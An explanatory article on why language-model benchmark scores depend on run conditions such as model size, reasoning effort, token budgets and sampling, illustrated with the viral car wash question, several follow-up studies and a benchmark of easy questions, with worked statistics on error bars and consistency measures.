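# Why benchmark results on language models depend on how they are run: model size, reasoning budget and self-checking

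## What a test of a language model holds fixed and what it leaves open

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of writing. To measure how good a model is, researchers usually give it a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and publish the percentage it answers correctly. People then quote that percentage as a fact about the model.

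A benchmark result depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. Whoever runs the test chooses the exact version of the model, how much it may write before answering, the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, and the number of tries. These choices are the run conditions, and changing them can turn a pass into a fail on the same question.

### Tokens and reasoning traces

Models read and write in tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. For each token of an answer, the model runs its whole network once over the text so far, which is called a forward pass, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice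 is, and this randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers.

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, which research papers often call a "chain of thought", consists of ordinary tokens, though the user often doesn't see them. OpenAI reports that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response, and it bills them as output.

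Two settings control the length of a model's reasoning trace. The first is reasoning effort, which developers train their models to respond to. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though not every model accepts every value. The second is the token budget, a hard limit at which the run stops. A run that reaches the limit while the model is still working can return no answer. Graders usually mark these truncated runs wrong, even if the model was close to the answer. OpenAI suggests that new users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output, so a score from a test with a 2,000-token limit may well reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

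### Why written steps add computation

The design of the network is the best reason to think that a model uses the trace to work out its answer, rather than writing it for show when it already has one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Within one forward pass, information moves up through the layers once and cannot go back down, so the network can do a huge number of computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the next pass starts at the bottom layer again with the new token as part of its input.

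In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) studied Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They calculated an upper limit on how many basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, a model can perform in sequence during the pass between one written token and the next. For the largest Gemma 3 model the limit is 11,662, and doubling the length of the text raises it by only 20. A model that writes a trace of 10,000 tokens chains 10,000 of these passes together.

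In theory, writing intermediate steps lets a transformer solve more kinds of problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) of size T can solve. Without those steps, the same transformer can only solve problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that the gain is small if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but substantial on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length.

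Suppose someone lists a hundred rearrangements of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. A person would note the arrangement after every move. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a problem of this type, with 60 possible final arrangements. Models that wrote the current arrangement after each move solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased these written steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Models that never learned to write steps solved short lists but failed when the list was too long for their number of layers.

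The same researchers erased the traces of open reasoning models on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop needs careful interpretation because a finished trace usually contains the answer, so erasing it removes the result as well as the working. Shuffling the trace's sentences did not reduce accuracy, presumably because the answer was still there. Nobody knows how well the best possible single pass could do on these problems, so the theory doesn't predict the size of the drop as it does for the cups.

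An older experiment avoids some of this, because the model learned to answer directly from the start. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes how researchers in 2021 trained a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on school arithmetic problems. It solved 20.6% of them with intermediate steps and 5.2% without. In the 2026 paper's own tests, written steps helped only on tasks that need one step after another. So the trace does help on some questions, but the theory gives no reason to expect a gain on a question that takes a single lookup or a quick comparison.

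### Several sizes under one name

Every token takes computation, and many jobs don't need the strongest model, so companies sell a family of models in several sizes. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. Astra costs a hundred times as much as Luna, though a news story might call either one "GPT-6". Anthropic's *Claude models explained* presents Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as different balances of intelligence, speed and cost.

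The smaller models in a family are faster and cheaper to run, but they don't always save money, since a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish the same job. Anthropic also cautions evaluators that starting with a smaller model can make it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the setup.

### Four kinds of checking

A person who hands in an exam early and a person who goes over every answer may know the same amount and still get different marks. Models can check their work too, but "the model checked its answer" can mean any of four procedures:

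- Rereading within the trace. The model writes a solution, goes back over it in the same trace and corrects a step before it commits to an answer. This needs no outside help, only enough effort and enough tokens.
- Resubmitting an answer. The model finishes, and a person or a program hands the answer back with a request to look again. No new facts arrive. The request may still act as a hint that something is wrong, and the model may drop a correct answer because of it.
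- Comparing several samples. Software puts the same question to the model many times and takes, say, the most common answer. This works when the wrong answers scatter and the right ones agree. A mistake that the model makes every time will win the vote.
- External feedback. The model learns something from outside about whether its work is right, such as the result of running its code or a grader's verdict.

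External feedback should be considered separately from the rest because it adds information that the model didn't have. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, 30 times each on six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, writing out one chain of steps scored 0.28 on average. Sampling several chains and taking a vote scored 0.23, so the extra samples didn't improve the score there. In a separate experiment on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the researchers replaced the rough scoring of partial solutions with exact scoring and kept the search procedure the same. Scores rose and varied less from run to run. An exact scorer is easy to build for a number puzzle, but most people who ask a chatbot a question have nothing like it.

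### Three questions a test can answer

It helps to write a score as a function of three things:

score = f(model, run conditions, question set)

Each of the three can change while the label on the chart stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, gives examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. One is the harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers. Switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%. The question set can also vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of technical trouble. The company that hosts a model can also affect the result.

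Which of these conditions is right depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know what users get by default, which calls for the version and effort setting that users have, an ordinary prompt and one try. Someone worried about dangerous abilities wants to know what the model can do when people try hard to bring those abilities out. Researchers call this elicitation, and it involves high reasoning effort, a large budget, good tools and a harness that suits the model. Too little of it, or under-elicitation, makes a model look weaker than it is. A third group wants to know what the model can do without written reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues care about this because reading the trace is a way of supervising a model, and it works only to the extent that the model needs to write its reasoning down.

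One run can't show what an ordinary user gets, what the model can do at its best, and whether it needs its reasoning trace, because these questions usually require different effort settings (the default, the maximum and none at all). Some conclusions do carry over, but only in one direction. If a model passes at its default setting, it can do the task, and no better elicitation is needed to show that. The pass doesn't show whether the model needed its trace. If it fails at the default setting, the user did get a wrong answer, but a better run might still succeed. A failure with reasoning switched off shows very little about what an ordinary user would get.

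It is also awkward to test what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets effort to "none", so an outsider can't switch its reasoning off that way. Even when a model accepts "none", the prompt can bring the reasoning back. One widely used OpenAI test script tells the model to "think step by step before answering", so a model with no hidden trace can still reason in its visible answer.

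Tuning a harness to each model brings out more ability but makes comparisons between models less fair. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to rank models, and using leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find out what the best systems can do. For its own question-and-answer tests, Epoch AI reports using each model's default temperature, a prompt that asks for step-by-step work but gives no examples, and no standing instructions.

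### How much of a score is chance

Suppose the model, the conditions and the questions are all settled. The score would still come out differently on another occasion, partly because the model may answer differently and partly because the questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators publish a standard error with every score. For questions marked right or wrong it is

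SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. The reasoning is short. One right-or-wrong result has variance p(1 − p), averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score. About 95% of the time, the true value should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

GPQA-Diamond, a popular benchmark, has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. At a score of 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 71% to 83%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take nearly 1,800 questions.

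Epoch AI noticed that popular test scripts for this benchmark use different prompts and default temperatures, with the temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. It tried various combinations on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That whole range fits inside the interval above, and Epoch AI judged the differences not statistically significant, although a gap that size would separate two models on a chart.

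Because every setting faced the same 198 questions, however, comparing results question by question is fairer than using the interval, since it removes the luck of which questions were on the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score. By that rule, a gap of 6 points is two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. But the gap is weaker evidence than this suggests, because 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several results, and the extremes of several noisy results will be far apart even if the settings make no difference. Epoch AI also saw variation of the same size with a single implementation. Noise is probably enough to explain the spread, though there could still be a true effect of two or three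 points, which the test is too small to detect.

Running the test several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, and that no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the score less precise. It also may not make runs more consistent, since Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much variation between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7.

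Scores on small tests are much less precise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) used a version of AIME with 30 questions, so one question is worth more than 3 percentage points. It recommends averaging at least ten runs. The standard error formula also becomes unreliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed with simulated tests that the formula's intervals are too narrow when there are few questions. If a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the standard error is zero. The paper suggests other methods, including a simple Bayesian one that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. If a model has tried a question once and failed, that method gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 84% for its success rate on that question. After ten failures in ten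 tries, the upper end falls to about 28%.

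## The car wash question: a viral failure tried on 53 models

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

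Many people took the answers as proof that language models cannot reason, while others blamed the question. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it means* quotes one commenter who wanted to forget the Turing test "if an LLM can't pass the car wash test" and another who called the example "stupid and unclear". Both sides mostly relied on single answers from chat apps.

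### Opper's test

Opper sells developers access to many companies' models through one gateway. Four days after the Mastodon post, it published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Opper gave 53 models the original question with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can place before a user's message). Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field with its reasoning. Opper left the other settings at each provider's defaults. It ran every model once, and then ten more times.

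On the single try, 11 models chose "drive". The ten further tries came out as follows:

| Correct out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and Kimi K2 Thinking (2) |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

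The models did about as well over ten tries as on the single try, with 106 correct answers in 530 calls (20%) compared with 11 in 53 (21%). Wunderlich wrote that the results got worse, since only 5 of the 11 models that passed the single try were right all ten times, but that is a stricter standard. A single try can make an unreliable model look better or worse than it is. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was right on the single try and then wrong ten times. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten.

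Some of the right answers came with poor reasons. In Opper's *1x run results*, Sonar's main reason for driving was the pollution from producing the food that a walker burns off. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller Google model, recommended driving as "more convenient" because of the need to transport "cleaning supplies and the car itself". The same records list each answer before its reason. If the models wrote them in that order, the text in the reasoning field came too late to help them work out the answer.

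To compare the models with people, Opper used Rapidata, a firm that collects answers from people online. It put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models scored higher. Sampling error is under half a percentage point, so the main uncertainty is how carefully people read the question. Trained raters do much better on questions of this type. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), raters judged 100 everyday questions with an unstated condition like the one in the car wash question, and 96.5% of their answers were right. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the study kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed.

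### What ten out of ten can show

Ten correct answers in a row don't prove that a model always gets the question right. If its success rate on one try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance of ten successes is p multiplied by itself ten times. The lowest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

A perfect score therefore shows only that the success rate is above about 74%. (The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues suggest gives a lower bound of about 72%, because it leaves out 2.5% at each end of the range instead of 5% at one end.) A model exactly as reliable as Rapidata's respondents would still score ten out of ten about 3.5% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes the top five models from the average respondent.

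The lower scores are just as imprecise. Wunderlich compared GPT-5's seven out of ten with the human 71.5%, but by the Bayesian method, seven out of ten is consistent with any success rate from 39% to 89%. By the same method, a model that failed all ten times could still have a success rate of up to about 28%. Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero is therefore too strong, even for the settings Opper used, and the test provides no evidence about other settings.

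### Small models, or thinking switched off

Chris Hay, a Distinguished Scientist at IBM, told IBM's magazine that the models that failed the question were typically smaller or had "thinking" switched off, and that a model was more likely to get it right the more tokens it could use. This became the usual defence of the models. Opper's scores allow a rough check of it, since the test included more than one model from several companies.

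The results for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fit the defence well. Grok-4 scored 10 and the non-reasoning version of Grok-4-1 scored 0. The reasoning version of Grok-4-1, which is a closer comparison, scored 8. Size seems to have mattered for OpenAI's models, as GPT-5 scored 7 and its small variants GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano both scored 0.

Other results don't fit. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, scored 10, while Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4. Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, scored only 2, against 0 for the version without thinking. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 0, while the ordinary Sonar Pro scored 4. However, Sonar Pro's correct answers relied on the same odd argument about food and pollution as Sonar's.

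Hay said "typically", so a few exceptions don't refute the defence, but they do show that a reasoning trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A trace that starts by comparing travel times can keep getting longer without ever addressing the need to bring the car. The success of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is harder to interpret, because a model that tends to answer "drive" for whatever reason would also score 10.

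### A default that changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

In the oddest result, GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both scored 0. Chance is a poor explanation, because if GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had the same success rate, all seven correct answers would come from GPT-5 only about once in 650 times. Taken at face value, these scores mean that OpenAI's newer models had got worse at common sense.

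OpenAI's documentation points to another explanation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, GPT-5 uses medium reasoning effort unless the developer specifies a level. The model pages for *GPT-5.1* and *GPT-5.2* both give the default as "none". Microsoft's programming reference, *ReasoningEffort type*, also lists no reasoning as the default for GPT-5.1 and medium as the default for all earlier models. So if Opper's gateway kept OpenAI's defaults, GPT-5 reasoned before it answered and the two newer models did not.

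The response times fit this account. GPT-5 took 5.65 seconds, GPT-5.1 took 1.87 and GPT-5.2 took 2.33. GPT-5-nano took 8.33 seconds and still got the answer wrong. Each time comes from a single call, though, and server load also affects response times.

The fall from 7 to 0 may well reflect the new default more than any loss of ability, but it still affected developers who left the setting alone. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* advises anyone using effort "none" to ask the model to "think" or outline its steps before answering, which Opper's bare question didn't do. OpenAI later raised the default, and its guide *Reasoning models* lists it as medium for GPT-5.5.

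Running Opper's exact test on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at medium effort would settle the matter, but no one seems to have published such a run. The closest available evidence is a series of trials in consumer chat apps. In May 2026, Horrocks asked ChatGPT a slightly different question for *The Carwash Test, Part II* (the user's car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away), using a fresh chat for each model and setting. Versions 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking with thinking off, and all but 5.4 recommended driving with thinking on.

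This only weakly supports the explanation for GPT-5.2. Horrocks reproduced the failures with thinking off on a fresh account, but reports no such repeat for the passes with thinking on. The four answers with thinking off were identical word for word, so they probably came from one shared source inside ChatGPT and should count as one failure instead of four. Microsoft's Copilot, running GPT-5.2 with thinking off, got the question right, though Horrocks had added an instruction to use only its own reasoning. In an earlier round, Horrocks's *The Carwash Test* of March 2026, GPT-5.2 in Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode argued for walking at length and in detail.

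Results for other companies' models were as mixed as in Opper's test. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed with thinking on and off, but a smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed both ways. Mistral Medium 3.5 failed in both its fast and thinking modes. In April, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, had reached the right answer in its reasoning trace, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". When Horrocks tried again in May, after an update, the model still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer. Grok 4.3 failed in its default mode, which sets the reasoning time automatically and stopped after 2 seconds. It passed in two other modes, after 4 and 23 seconds. So for users who keep the default settings, the result can depend on how much reasoning time the app allots.

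### Making the model write down the goal

Jo tested whether writing out steps in the visible answer would help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0 in Opper's test. Jo changed the distance to 100 metres and tried six prompts 20 times each at temperature 0.7:

| Prompt | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 |
| Told to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 |
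| Adviser, plus four steps to write out | 17 |
| Adviser, plus the steps and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

The four steps were Situation, Task, Action and Result, a formula people learn for job interviews. At the Task step, the model had to state what needed to be done. In all 17 correct answers it wrote about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it wrote about getting the person there. Each token a model generates depends on the text before it, so a model that has written "get your car to the car wash" is more likely to answer "drive".

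The facts added less, although they placed the car in the driveway and the user at home. The gap between 6 and 17 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Sonnet 4.5 evidently had what it needed to answer correctly, but whether it did depended on what it wrote first. Jo followed each failure by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" When the original prompt was bare, the model then corrected itself 95% of the time. As Jo acknowledges, the question contains a heavy hint, so these recoveries don't show that the model would catch the mistake if simply asked to check.

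Jo had come across the problem while developing InterviewMate, a program that coaches people through job interviews. Its prompt included the same four steps. When InterviewMate began to answer "walk", Jo ran a second experiment, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off. With the short prompt from the first study, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100 in a longer check. With the same four steps inside InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

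Jo blames the long prompt's instruction to lead with specifics, which pushed the model to give its answer before its reasons. In one separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, concluded that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That trial is a vivid example, but the main experiment doesn't quite match it. With the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after the wrong recommendation. The long prompt also asked for 30 to 60 words and had the model play a job candidate, and either instruction could have cut the reasoning short. No condition changed only the order. Sonnet 4.6 was also not tested on the bare question, so its perfect score doesn't show how much the four steps helped it. The two studies do show that a prompt that works well on its own can fail inside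 a larger one. Such a prompt may not carry over to other models either. *The Car Wash Problem*, which repeats the first study on the open model Qwen3-14B, concludes that the best prompt depends on the model.

### SaliTrap: 1,145 questions built to catch models out

One question can't show how common this kind of mistake is. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that hide an impossible step among prices, times and distances. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The average item contains six distracting numbers. To pass, a model has to point out the problem early and decline to work out the plan.

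The researchers tested 12 models on the items with no system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of items. Eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. More models fell into the trap on items with more numbers.

The researchers chose items that made models fail, so these percentages don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They ran each draft on one of four strong models, and if that model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the item to hide the trap better. Only drafts that produced failures went into the benchmark, with up to five versions of the same scenario. The four strong models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-R1. All four were also among the 12 tested, so the ranking may be unfair to them. Google researchers later in 2026 similarly built Humanity's First Exam from easy questions that some model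 had already got wrong. Wu and colleagues also capped each response at 8,192 tokens, about a third of what OpenAI advises new users to reserve for its reasoning models.

Wu and colleagues claim that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Many responses mentioned the problem but carried out the impossible plan anyway. The researchers took these responses from four models and asked again in three ways: with a mild hint to check that the plan was feasible, with the trap spelled out, and with a plain question about the underlying fact. All four models answered the plain question correctly in more than 90% of cases. Spelling out the trap worked about as well, but that is weaker evidence because it gives the answer away.

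The researchers re-asked only about responses that had already mentioned the trap, where the model fairly clearly had the knowledge. For DeepSeek-R1, these cases made up 16% of the benchmark, and responses with no objection at all made up 60%. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 44% and 29%. This is good evidence that a model can state a fact and then ignore it, but there is much less evidence about why so many responses never raised the problem. Jo's experiments help a little, because Sonnet 4.5 went from complete failure to 85% without any new facts, but they cover only one question.

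Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check feasibility first raised the scores of the two models they tried it on. But every item in SaliTrap contains a trap, so the test can't show whether the instruction would also make a model object to sensible requests.

### After the question became famous

Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, told IBM's magazine that people could no longer reproduce the failure at home because the example was all over Reddit and had "been learned". Horrocks's trials in May show that this wasn't true of every model. But now that the question is well known, a correct answer is weaker evidence that a model can reason. A model may say "drive" because its training data contained the question and the answer, or because a company fixed this one case without fixing the underlying weakness.

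Li and colleagues found a way to test for that. They wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a word or two. In one version an unstated condition rules out the tempting answer, and in the other it doesn't. A person can't carry a couch home on foot, for example, but can carry a lamp. In the car wash case, someone who only wants to buy a gift card there should walk. The score for each model is

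S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often the model picks the cautious option (such as driving) when the condition applies, and p(R) is how often it picks that option when the condition has been removed. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, even though it would get ten out of ten on Opper's question.

Ten models, in versions available in July 2026, answered each question seven times at their default reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Opper's five perfect scorers, chose correctly every time the condition applied, but it chose the cautious option 18% of the time when there was no reason to, for a score of 0.82. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human raters, who scored 0.87. Most models erred mainly by being too cautious, which the viral question could not have revealed.

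The models also still had the original weakness with questions where an object has to be at the destination. They answered 73% of these correctly, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. GPT-5.4 got only 47% of them right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. The models ran on default settings, so these figures don't show how much better they would do with more reasoning.

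Prompts helped little. The researchers tried three instructions on four of the models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain, of 0.04, when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. This is compatible with Jo's much larger improvement, because models that were already right on most questions had little room to gain. Jo also measured only the case where driving is correct, so nobody knows whether the four steps would also have made Sonnet 4.5 recommend driving to buy a gift card.

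Li and colleagues also ran the car wash question itself on seven open models, with six different wordings. They measured how likely each model was to choose "walk" or "drive" as its next word, instead of letting it write an answer. Six models preferred walking every time. The seventh, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, preferred driving in all six wordings, though Opper had found it right only once in ten tries. When the researchers varied the distance, this model only weakly preferred walking short distances in the first place, even to a coffee shop ten metres away.

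## Humanity's First Exam: small models and low effort on easy questions

Most of the car wash evidence comes from one question and a few tries per model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 easy questions, six times each. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising. The models had no system prompt and no tools, so they couldn't search the web or run code. The researchers, who work at Google, ran every model at both high and low reasoning effort, so the exam shows the effects of model size and effort on the same questions.

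### How the researchers chose the questions

The researchers started from popular social media posts about silly mistakes by models, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be simple, need no special knowledge, and make a model look absurd if it failed. At least one model from a panel of five older models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to fail the question at least once in four tries. The researchers then wrote four variants of each question, keeping the task but changing the names, wording or picture. In one family of variants, the model has to list the colours of certain letters in a sign, such as the third letter of each word or every vowel. At least one model on the panel, which had grown to seven, also had to fail each variant.

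Four people then answered each original question using only pen and paper. If fewer than three people answered correctly, the researchers dropped the question's whole family. They dropped another 115 families after checking for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Finally, they removed one variant from each remaining family, picking a flawed variant if there was one and an easy one otherwise. This left 136 families of four questions each. The questions come with pictures in 79 families and are text only in the other 57.

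As with SaliTrap, the failure rates don't carry over to everyday use because of how the questions were selected. Choosing questions this way can also affect rankings. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering questions with a strong model made them harder for every model tested and, on two language tests, greatly distorted the models' relative performance. None of the 18 models in Google's main results was on the panel, and 16 came out after the researchers finished collecting questions. But the panel did include some of their predecessors. Three of the seven panel models were Google's, three were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's, which might favour OpenAI.

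Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured a similar effect on a set of programming tasks. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, models from that line outside the panel scored 0.66 points lower than comparable models. Google used a different selection rule, so the figure doesn't apply directly. Still, OpenAI's best model leads Anthropic's best by 4.4 points on single tries, which is probably too much for the make-up of the panel to explain.

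"Easy" here means that most people, but not all, get the question right. On the original questions that stayed in the exam, 90.8% of individual human answers were correct, a figure that is inflated because questions people found harder had already been removed. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries across the whole exam. People did not answer the variants or repeat any questions, so there is no human score for consistency.

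### Right once and right every time

Suppose a model answers the same question n times and gets c of the answers right. Now pick k of those answers at random. The chance that at least one of them is right is called pass@k, and the chance that all of them are right is called pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. When k is 1, both formulas give c/n, the ordinary score on a single try. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

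Google used six answers per question and set k to 4. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its pass@4 on that question is 100%, because any four of its answers must include a right one. Its pass^4 is 33%, because 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one.

To score a family, write a₁ to a₄ for the pass@k scores on its four questions and b₁ to b₄ for the pass^k scores:

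family pass@k = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^k = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are. Family pass^4 is strict because a single wrong answer among the 24 a model gives per family cuts its score for that family to 33%.

The right measure depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a chatbot a question once cares about the score on a single try. A company that runs a model thousands of times with nobody checking needs it to be right every time. Pass@k matters when one success is enough, as it would be for an attacker who can keep trying. The scores can be very different for the same model:

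| Model and effort | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest tested | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest tested | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna, highest tested | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, highest tested | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

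If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every try, its chance of being right 16 times in a row would be

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

Its actual score was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. It gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 tries, roughly as many as if it had missed a dozen questions on all six tries and got everything else right. Its pass@4 and pass^4 scores were also close, which shows that it almost always got a given question right every time or wrong every time.

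GPT-6 Luna was much less consistent. Its pass@4 was about 25 points higher than its pass^4, so it got many questions right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability. They cite the top 12 models' scores on family pass@4, which were all at least 99.3%. But that measure is very generous, because a model gets full marks for a family if it solves one of the four questions, even if it always gets another one wrong. On individual questions, Luna had about a 15% chance of getting no right answer in four tries. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall on family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

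Whether these failures show a missing ability depends partly on how ability is defined. A model that counts the keys correctly in three pictures but always miscounts them in a fourth can evidently count keys, but it can't do so reliably in every picture. This pattern was common. Each of the top 12 models made all its errors on a single question in 61% to 85% of the families where it made any. Different models also tended to miss the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models failed it in 78 of 108 tries and failed the other three questions 11 times in total. The researchers had checked this family for ambiguity, so something about that question may well be hard for models.

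### Smaller models on the same questions

GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the strict measure, while the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 25.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, came last with 18.6%. But Luna and Flash-Lite both scored over 98% on family pass@4, so they could solve at least one question in nearly every family.

On single tries, Luna was wrong about 25% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 3%. Anyone can therefore easily get a screenshot of Luna failing one of these questions, but it is poor evidence about Astra.

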